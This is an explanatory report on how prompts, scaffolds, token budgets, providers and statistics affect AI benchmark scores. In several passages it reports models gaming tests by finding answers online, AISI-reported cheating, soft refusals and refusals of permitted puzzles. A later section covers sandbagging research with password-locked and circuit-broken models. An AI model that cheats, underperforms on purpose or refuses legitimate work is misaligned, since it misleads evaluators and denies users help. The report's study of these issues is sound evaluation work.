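Gains are in percentage points, except that HealthBench's gain from a larger budget is in its own points. The last two columns overlap, so their gains can't be added. The gains from larger budgets on HLE and FrontierMath varied widely between models, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a gain of 11.7 points there is little more than one extra problem solved. The coding tests gained little, probably because their usual budgets were already large. More tokens made almost no difference on HealthBench, even though its usual budget was small.

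### Tools and web search

A model uses a tool by writing a request, such as a calculation or a search. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The tool helps only if it supplies something the task needs. A calculator would help little with the GPQA question about two quantum states, because the hard part is knowing how lifetime relates to energy.

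Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed early experiments of this kind in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In one, researchers trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translation system. It did better than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge. But it didn't get significantly better at translation, even with the translation system.

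Tools can also let a model find the answers. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes models that were supposed to repair faulty programs but looked up the existing repair in the project's version history or online. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* removes the later history and allows no network access. If a knowledge test is meant to measure research skills, the evaluator can't switch off web access and has to keep checking which pages contain the answers.

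### Several tries, with a vote or a selector

An evaluator can ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. This raises the score if the model is usually right, but lowers it if the model usually makes the same mistake.

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. On half of them, the model is right in 80% of tries, and on the other half in only 30%. Its average score with one try is 55%. If it answers each question three times, independently, the majority is right on 89.6% of the first half and 21.6% of the second. The average is then 55.6%, barely higher than with one try. A perfect selector, one that always recognises a correct answer among the candidates, would raise the score to about 82%, because at least one of the three answers is right that often.

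Real selectors are less reliable. A computer can check programs and formal proofs, but for other questions the selector is often another model that rates the candidates, and it may score a convincing wrong answer above a correct one.

McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points on HLE when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the 9.3-point gain is generous, because the researchers counted any correct submission, including one the model later replaced. When they counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A student who gets three different explanations of a regression coefficient has the same difficulty, because nothing on the screen shows which one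 to keep.

### The scaffold

For longer tasks, the scaffold combines many of these choices, and it may also make the model plan first or check its result.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds with five models. GAIA is a benchmark of practical tasks for an AI assistant, which may involve browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model takes three roles in turn: a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then starts afresh with the plan in front of it. These are the results on 86 questions of medium difficulty, with three attempts at each:

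| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.5 scores seven points higher than Gemini when both use the ReAct scaffold, but Gemini scores almost four points higher when both write a plan first. Testing the two models with different scaffolds could also change the gap considerably.

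Starace's main result for Claude Opus is a 28-point difference between the three roles and ReAct, twice the 14 points in the table. The table counts failed attempts as wrong, including many by the Claude models that a software fault interrupted when they used the two planning scaffolds. Without the interrupted attempts, Opus scores 84% with the three roles and 56% with ReAct. The real difference is probably between 14 and 28 points. Counting the interrupted attempts as wrong makes it look too small, because some would have succeeded, but excluding them may make it look too large, because they may have been on harder questions than the rest.

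ReAct also had a different web tool and no text editor, so its results don't depend only on the order of planning and acting. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so they are easier to compare. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the three roles, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with a single plan. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off. That reasoning normally includes some planning, so the differences might be smaller in ordinary use.

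Coding tests show differences of a similar size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real programs, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAIS ran OpenAI's models on SWE-Bench Pro with a bare command line and with Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. The gap was 25 points for the older GPT-5.

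The choice of scaffold can change the score, partly because developers prepare their models for particular scaffolds. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that some models often failed to operate Epoch AI's tools. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 33% with those tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

Some large gaps between scaffolds, which many researchers call harnesses, come from how fully the scaffold is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Chance also affects scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks and found that the same model solved up to four more tasks with one scaffold than with another. But when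 the researchers repeated one run with nothing changed, the model solved 13 tasks instead of 11.

On some tests, the choice of scaffold hardly changes the score. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where models organise scattered information, found differences between scaffolds of at most 2.3 points for seven of nine models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which compared average effects across many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

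However, averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In Starace's results, Haiku and Gemini together average 58.9% with the three roles and 54.3% with a single plan, a gap of under five points, but one model gained 20 points from the three roles and the other lost 11. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore divides the variation in scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, the fit between the two, and chance. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, also found that no scaffold was consistently better for all models, and concluded that a score means little unless the report names the scaffold.

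### Further training

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also fine-tune it, which means training it further. A small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to teach the model an answer format or how to use a browser, and larger amounts can add knowledge. Davidson and colleagues describe a case in which Google researchers trained models further on scientific and mathematical text. The resulting model with 8 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 540 billion on a hard mathematics test.

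The extra training used about a tenth as much computing power as the original training, so it is debatable whether the model already had the ability to reach the higher score. This may not matter much for an assessment of misuse if people can download the model, because they can then train it further too.

### The scorer and the provider

The evaluator must then score each reply. A short program can look for the letter of the chosen answer, but it may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Ariel and colleagues scored replies once by a strict format and once by their content. Human raters confirmed that 98.1% of the answers accepted only on content were correct. Many benchmarks use another language model to grade free-text answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect on scores.

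The last choice, which an evaluator may not notice making, is which company runs the model. Several companies can serve the same downloadable model over the internet, and Epoch AI found that GPQA Diamond scores varied between them for every model it tested. Some providers refused requests because there were too many, some returned empty or unfinished replies, and some cut replies off earlier than their advertised limits. The setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason never reached Amazon's service, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

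When a request still failed after several tries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer. It normally fixes such errors before it publishes a score, so these results show what could happen if an evaluator doesn't read the logs. The errors affected new models more than established ones, which is a problem because people most want scores for a model just after its release.

Other tests also show that the provider matters. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the same version of gpt-oss, and their accuracy on a mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that changing only the software that runs the model often changed accuracy by several points. This rarely changed the ranking, because most of the models' scores were far apart, but it could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

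### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare these methods when one adds ten points to a mathematics test and another adds five to a coding test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the **compute-equivalent gain**. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training (the compute) to get the same improvement without the method. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the method, and an unaided model would need compute C′ to reach that score, then:

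compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. The pair scored higher than a model with 175 billion parameters that gave a single answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train. A model would need even more training compute to match the pair's score with a single answer, so the gain is greater than 26-fold.

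To estimate the gain rather than set a lower limit, researchers sometimes assume that multiplying training compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. In one case, a better verifier added 8 points, while a model trained with 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher. Under this assumption, the verifier's gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200 raised to the power 8/20, or about 8.

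The following figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. The gain compares training compute and leaves out the expense of each answer, which the costs show.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | over 26 on one language test, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 times |
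| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 in mathematics and factual knowledge, none in translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Agent scaffold that explores several approaches | over 10 in programming | none | 80 times |
| Verifier that picks from 100 solutions | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on scientific and mathematical text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |

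The measure assumes that the compared models belong to the same family and that their developers used training compute as efficiently as possible. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, where this was often untrue. For example, the largest model in the step-by-step experiments had too little training for its size. This made extra compute look less useful and the step-by-step prompt look more useful. The gains from the prompt were smaller in later models.

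A large value can also mean that extra training does little for the task, not that the method does a lot. Under the straight-line assumption, the estimate for one combination of further training and voting was 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. If no model can do the task without the tool, the gain has no meaningful value. The figures are therefore most useful as rough evidence that cheap changes after training could improve performance as much as a much larger training run. Readers also can't multiply them to predict the combined effect of several methods, because the methods may fix the same mistakes.

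### Why scaffolds still matter when prompts do not

Developers have since built some of these methods into the models. Current models usually reason before answering and follow a requested format, so instructions to do either are mostly redundant. A GPQA question also contains all the information the model will get, so once the task is clear, different wording can't supply a missing fact about physics.

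On a long task, the scaffold affects whether the model can, for example, open the right file, notice that a command has failed, or remember something it found an hour ago. Small differences also accumulate. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 67% of cases (0.98²⁰). If a better scaffold halves the mistakes, so that each step is right 99% of the time, the success rate rises to 82%. On a task with one step, the same improvement would add one percentage point. Real tasks are more forgiving, since a model can often correct a mistake, but the scaffold also affects how easily it can do that.

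### A common set-up or the best one

Evaluators who want to compare models usually give them all the same set-up, so that a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. For simple question sets, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature, gives no worked examples, and runs the test up to 16 times. For coding, it recommends a standard scaffold.

A shared set-up can suit some models better than others. With CAIS's bare command line, OpenAI's models scored lower than with OpenAI's own product, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. Standard set-ups also go out of date. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold, testing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. It retested the most important models and now leaves the old results out of its main graph. Mixing old and new results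 would have made the improvement in models look larger than it was.

To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator needs the best set-up for that model, which may be the developer's own product. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that people may even step in when something irrelevant stops the model, such as a website's test for whether a visitor is human. For dangerous capabilities, Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best methods available and treating the result as a lower limit, because someone may find a better method later. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up while watching the score may end up with one that works mainly on those questions.

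The two kinds of score measure different things, so a ranking that mixes them is hard to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test configuration unless it describes how the evaluator elicited the capability. McFadyen and colleagues suggest publishing scores at a range of token budgets instead of a single figure. Readers could then compare models at the same budget and see whether the scores were still rising at the largest one.

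A student's set-up may differ from both the common one and the best one. Evaluators usually reach a model through an interface for programmers (an API), while most students use a chat window, where the company has added its own instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that accuracy could differ between the two even when both nominally offered the same model. The researchers repeated part of the test from three accounts at each company and got similar results, so differences between accounts are unlikely to explain the gap.

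## How can an evaluator tell whether a test shows all a model can do?

Since the set-up can change a score by 20 points or more, a wrong answer may mean that the model lacks the ability to answer the question, or that the evaluator asked in a way that didn't bring the ability out. A right answer is easier to interpret, because once the evaluator has ruled out guessing, copying and cheating, it shows that the model can produce that answer under those conditions. Evaluators can't assume that a model didn't cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity skills.

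### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can or can't solve a certain type of problem. With a hasty set-up, a model that has the ability would show it only 40% of the time. A model without it never passes, because the evaluator checks the solutions. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability anyway is:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

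The failure lowers the estimated chance that the model has the ability only from 50% to about 38%. With a thorough set-up that brings out the ability 95% of the time, the same failure lowers it to about 5%. A success raises it to 100% in both cases. Real evaluators don't know these rates, so they need other evidence that their set-up is closer to the thorough one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's mistaken beliefs because she misunderstands the question's wording. Similarly, a model may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Comparisons with people can also be uneven, because human participants may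 get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A single verified success doesn't show that a model is reliable, but it does refute the claim that the model can never do the task.

An evaluator could misuse this reasoning to excuse every failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper, therefore requires a plausible explanation of the failure that is better than the absence of the ability. One of its examples is a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. An evaluator can test such an explanation. If the tokens are the problem, the model should count better with spaces between the letters. If it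 doesn't, the explanation is less convincing.

### Setting up an elicitation experiment

Formal guidance on how to do this is recent. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes a checklist that the institute introduced for its own teams because elicitation methods were often inconsistent. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, published draft guidance on automated benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the draft's practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science then built on the draft in its own guidance, which gives outside evaluators more specific advice on elicitation.

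Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions about regression and wants to know how well a model can answer them with a good set-up. The evaluator first writes down the ability to be tested, the methods to try and when to stop. The Network considers it best practice to preregister such a plan, which means having it reviewed and approved before work with the model begins. The evaluator also chooses a baseline to measure later improvements against, in this case the question alone with the model's default settings.

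The evaluator next divides the questions into three groups that don't overlap. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the set-up and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 questions, that could mean 5, 145 and 50. An evaluator with a very large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

The evaluator uses the five exploratory questions for a pilot, reading every reply and looking for obvious faults, such as explanations cut off by a token limit. The Network also recommends using these questions to check that results are broadly consistent with published scores, since a provider may be running a degraded version of the model. Five questions can reveal only a large difference, so it makes sense to repeat this check with the baseline score on the 145 tuning questions.

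The evaluator can then use the tuning questions to try other instructions, more thinking time or statistical software, and record what each change did. The 50 final questions stay unread until the set-up is fixed. According to the Network, failing to keep the two sets of questions separate is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

For example, suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 70% with each prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will score about 82% on average by chance, but its expected score on new questions would still be 70%. The overestimate is usually smaller in practice, because some questions are hard whatever the prompt.

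For the final result, the evaluator runs both the baseline and the tuned set-up on the 50 unseen questions. If the evaluator ran only the tuned set-up, a higher score than before might just mean that these questions were easier.

### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed, so evaluators read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times.

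The researchers found several problems that weren't visible in the scores. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. Other models gave up after a first attempt, which AISI calls a soft refusal. These models said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for someone else to follow. The researchers checked for some of these behaviours in only part of the transcripts, and they didn't test which ones a better set-up would have prevented.

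Sorting failures by cause helps, because failures with the same mark can mean very different things. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, used a second model to read each low-scoring attempt and assign it one of five causes. On a task that involved connecting a set of points into triangles, the model output that the task was infeasible and gave an empty answer, which reveals very little about how well it can do geometry. On another task, a model got every item in a sequence right except one borderline case.

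The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of cause when a model fails. Some are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt or a faulty tool, some are limitations that some users could overcome in some situations but not consistently, and others are fundamental limits of the model. In the regression test, a reply that stops halfway is easy to fix. If the model has all the correlations, plenty of time and working software, and still can't explain why the sign changed, it is more likely to lack the ability.

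After fixing a problem, the evaluator should rerun all the questions, including those the model answered correctly. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and the evaluator makes a change that has no effect, then reruns only the questions the model missed. The expected score still rises from 70% to 91% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7), because the model gets a second try at those questions.

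### Equal effort, and when to stop

A developer that spends a week tuning prompts for its own model and an hour on a competitor's may find its own model ahead for that reason alone. The Network wants evaluators to score all models by the same rules, but lets them adapt prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators could keep the effort equal by giving each model the same number of working hours, trial set-ups or tokens.

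A test can favour one model even when every model has the same token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, reports that newer models gain more than older ones from larger budgets, so a low limit hides more of what the newer models can do. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models had at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that would take a skilled person longer also needed more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

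AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising at the end of a test as a lower bound. An evaluator can reasonably keep raising the token limit until the score levels off, which happened within the usual budget on HealthBench. The evaluator might also decide in advance to stop revising the prompt after five changes in a row bring no clear improvement on the tuning questions.

A plateau applies only to the method that the evaluator varied. More thinking time may no longer help when a better tool still would.

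The evaluator then reports the attempts that didn't help along with those that did. AISI asks its researchers to do this so that colleagues don't repeat work, but these reports also help outside readers judge a failure. A score that stays at 60% across 30 documented set-ups is much better evidence of a limit than a score of 60% from a single prompt.

Academic papers often leave out basic details of how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models said whether reasoning was switched on or off, and only 18.4% of all full-text papers gave the date of the test. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If such an abstract says that AI can't explain regression, a reader may be unable to tell whether the researchers tested a small model with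 its reasoning switched off.

### Refusals

When an evaluator scores only correct answers, a refusal counts as a mistake. One model in AISI's transcripts refused to engage with the puzzles in about 30% of its attempts. It typically entered its apologies in the tool for submitting solutions, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The researchers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't tried.

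Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 biology questions and answers 64 of the other 80 correctly. It scores 64% if refusals count as mistakes and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. If it had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from 64% to 84%. The 80% figure is a good estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because refusals tend to cluster on particular topics.

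Developers can get a better estimate of what a model can do by also testing a version trained to refuse less. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they keep such "low-refusal models" for assessment only. People can sometimes get around a public model's refusals with manipulative prompts or further training, so a score that counts refusals as inability would understate the risk. Developers may also give these versions extra training in the capability they are worried about. A higher score than the public model's can then come from the extra training as well as from fewer refusals.

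For a learner, however, a refusal is a failure. If a biology student asks a harmless question about viruses and the model won't answer, it doesn't help the student that another version would have answered. An evaluator who wants to know how useful a model is to students should test the version students can use, and report refusals separately from mistakes. The Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice.

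### Models with deliberately hidden abilities

A model could also deliberately do worse on a test than it is able to, which evaluators call sandbagging.

When elicitation finds nothing more, the evaluator usually can't tell whether the method failed or there was nothing to find. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoided this uncertainty by using models in which the researchers had hidden abilities. They trained some models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. They trained others with circuit-breaking, which made the hidden abilities harder to recover by disrupting the models' internal processing. Then they tried to recover the abilities without the password.

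On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques recovered the real ability of both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques also seemed to work better than using one alone. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

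The multiple-choice result is reassuring for tests such as GPQA, but the programming result is less so. An evaluator who had tried only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that the circuit-broken models couldn't do the task. These cases were artificial, though. An ability masked by a confusing instruction may be much easier to recover than one that researchers hid on purpose.

In this experiment, the researchers knew the model already had the ability. An evaluator who fine-tunes an ordinary model and gets a higher score may have taught it something new, though a large gain after only a few training examples would suggest otherwise. Outside evaluators also often lack the access needed to fine-tune a company's model.

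### Scores that no learner would reach

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high for its purpose. A statistician who tests a model on the card-debt question might tell it to look at how income and credit limit are related, compare people with the same limit and check for a curve. This prompt contains much of the answer, and a student who could write it would hardly need the explanation. If the statistician had also tuned the prompt on the test questions, the score would be higher than even other statisticians could expect on new questions.

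AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent malicious users with different skills and resources. These users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know the subject well enough to write good prompts and judge the replies, and how much computing power they can afford. A first-year student and a professor with a research budget differ in the same ways.

To test a model as students use it, an evaluator could collect questions that students have typed, enter them into the chat product that students use and score the first reply. A test through a programming interface would be a poor substitute because its results can differ from the chat product's. Even a test with the chat product measures only the replies, and students may get less from a model than it can give.

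### A ceiling or typical use

Anyone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most that determined people could get from it. A test that misses a dangerous ability may do more harm than one that leads to unnecessary precautions. Elicitation methods also improve, often quickly after a model's release. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for later improvements or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

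In education too, a ceiling can help a company that wants to build a statistics tutor estimate what a well-designed product might achieve with an existing model. AISI also thinks elicitation experiments may help forecast what later models will be able to do, so what a model achieves with an elaborate set-up today may indicate what students will get from a simple prompt in the future.

But a model's best score is weak evidence about the answers that students get from their own short prompts, and the Network doesn't require elicitation to aim for the upper bound. The model with the highest best score can also be the worse choice for students. Suppose Model A gets 90% with the best set-up and 60% with students' own prompts, while Model B gets 80% and 75%. A company building a tutor may prefer Model A, but students who write their own prompts are better off with Model B.

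The highest capability a test finds also depends on what the evaluator assumes about the user. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match the amount of elicitation to what the relevant malicious users could realistically do, given their resources and alternatives. A well-funded group might train the model further, while a less skilled person would mostly rely on easily found tools and tricks.

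The best solution is for evaluators to say whose use the score is meant to represent. The description can be short enough to print beside the score, such as "first-year students, their own prompts, the free chat product, one reply" or "a team of programmers, further training allowed, 10 million tokens per task". An evaluator who can run both tests should use the same questions and scoring rules for each and publish both scores. If the student score is far below the other, better prompts or a better product might help students. If both scores are low, students will probably need to use a different model or the textbook instead.

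## How many answers does a reliable score need?

A score depends partly on chance. A different set of 198 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. Asking the same questions again would also have changed the score, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Repeating the questions averages out this variation, but only new questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

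### The margin of error on one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from its true value by chance. For a proportion p of correct answers to n questions, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 74% to 86%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The same formula applies to groups of students, but recruiting people costs far more than adding questions.

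Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which brought these methods together for tests of language models, treats the questions as a random sample from a very large imaginary pool. The Diamond questions were strictly selected, so the pool here is questions that would have passed the same selection, not physics or chemistry questions in general. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the answer key is wrong or the model has seen the questions before, adding more questions of the same kind won't correct the score.

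Sometimes a test includes every question that matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. A candidate only has to know those questions, so the only chance variation that matters is in the answers.

### Asking the same questions again

Suppose one model always answers the same 80% of the questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, while another has an 80% chance of getting any question right. A single run has a standard error of 2.8 points for both. Averaging ten runs reduces the second model's standard error to 0.9 points, but the first model's stays at 2.8 because every run gives the same results.

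Real models are somewhere in between. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two thirds. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. By Miller's formula, going from 8 runs to 32 would reduce the standard error by only about 8%.

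*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, treats all the answers to one question as a group. Otherwise, an evaluator who asks each question ten times would put 1,980 answers into the formula and get 0.9 points for both models, which is far too small for the first.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give its most likely answer every time, unless people will use the model that way. If a model gets one yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, at temperature zero it would always get the first right and the second wrong. This makes scores vary more from question to question, which repeated runs can't average out, and it can also change the average score.

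### Comparing two models

Suppose one model scores 80% and another scores 74%, each on its own set of 198 questions. Their standard errors are 2.8 and 3.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.1²) = 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the six-point gap runs from about −2 to 14 points, so the second model could be slightly better.

The evaluator can learn more by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question. Wang uses exams to explain why. A student who scored 60% last year may have had an easier exam than a student who scored 50% this year. If both had sat the same exam, an easier exam could not explain the higher score.

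In a paired comparison like this, only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the gap. If the first model alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, then:

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the first model answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and the second answers 146, a gap of six points. If only the first model is right on 20 questions and only the second is right on 8, the standard error of the gap is 2.6 points and the confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If those counts are 40 and 28, the gap is the same, but the standard error is 4.1 points and the interval includes zero. Pairing the answers by question reduces the standard error when the models tend to miss the same questions, as models with similar scores usually do.

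Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models that each get about half the questions right must score 11 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging many answers to each question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Using both helps because, after pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation in the models' answers rather than the choice of questions, and averaging reduces that variation.

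Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who see only the published scores. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, a gap would then have to be at least 5.6 points to be significant, so a six-point gap is borderline. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), which compared several ways of using a model on the same 150 questions, reports a similar limit of five to six points.

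These thresholds are too low for planning a test. If the true gap is exactly at the threshold, the measured gap will fall below it about half the time. Miller instead calculates the gap that a test would detect 80% of the time. For 198 questions and invented but reasonable values for the variation, that gap is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points. To detect a three-point gap, an evaluator would need nearly 1,000 questions.

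Leaderboards make false alarms more likely. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 64%. The *evalci* library can correct for this by applying a stricter significance threshold to each comparison.

### Questions that belong together

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. If 198 questions came from 66 passages, and the model got all three questions about each passage right or all three wrong, the test would contain only 66 independent results. The standard error of an 80% score would be 4.9 points instead of 2.8, and the interval would run from about 70% to 90%.

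Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how similar the results are within each group. With Anthropic's models, the clustered error on DROP, a reading test, was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, about three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.62 points instead of 0.86. An evaluator who wrote ten versions of the card-debt question would have the same problem.

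Published margins of error are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half the correct size, the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as the published one.

### Right at least once, or right every time

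Even a very precise average doesn't show how consistently a model answers. Evaluators use three measures for this. **pass@1** is the chance that a single try is right, **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and **pass^k** is the chance that all k are right. If a model has a chance p of getting a question right, and the tries are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

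If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.7⁴, or 24%. An impressive answer posted online may be the best of many tries, so it is closer to evidence about pass@k than about pass@1, the chance of success on a single try.

You can't calculate these measures from the average score on a whole test. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 70%, but its pass^4 is 51%, because it never fails on the first half.

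Evaluators collect several answers to each question. From n answers, they estimate pass^k by calculating how often k answers picked at random would all be right. With five right answers out of six, there are 15 ways to pick four answers, and 5 of them leave out the wrong one, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. The estimate of pass@4, the chance that at least one of four answers is right, is 100%, because only one of the six answers is wrong.

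### GPQA Diamond, 100 times over

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini each of the 198 Diamond questions 100 times with each of four prompts. They counted a question as passed under three standards, which required all 100 answers, at least 90 or at least 51 to be right. The table gives the results for the standard prompt, as the share of questions passed minus the 25% they used to represent guessing.

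| Right answers needed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | +5.1 points | +4.5 points |
| At least 90 | +11.1 points | +7.6 points |
| At least 51 | +21.7 points | +14.1 points |

Under the strictest standard, neither model scored significantly above 25%. GPT-4o answered only about 30% of the questions correctly every time, and almost half of the questions correctly most of the time. Meincke and colleagues describe the models' results under the strictest standard as no better than a random guess, which understates what the models did. Someone who guesses gets 25% of single answers right, but has practically no chance of getting the same question right 100 times in a row, or even 51 times out of 100.

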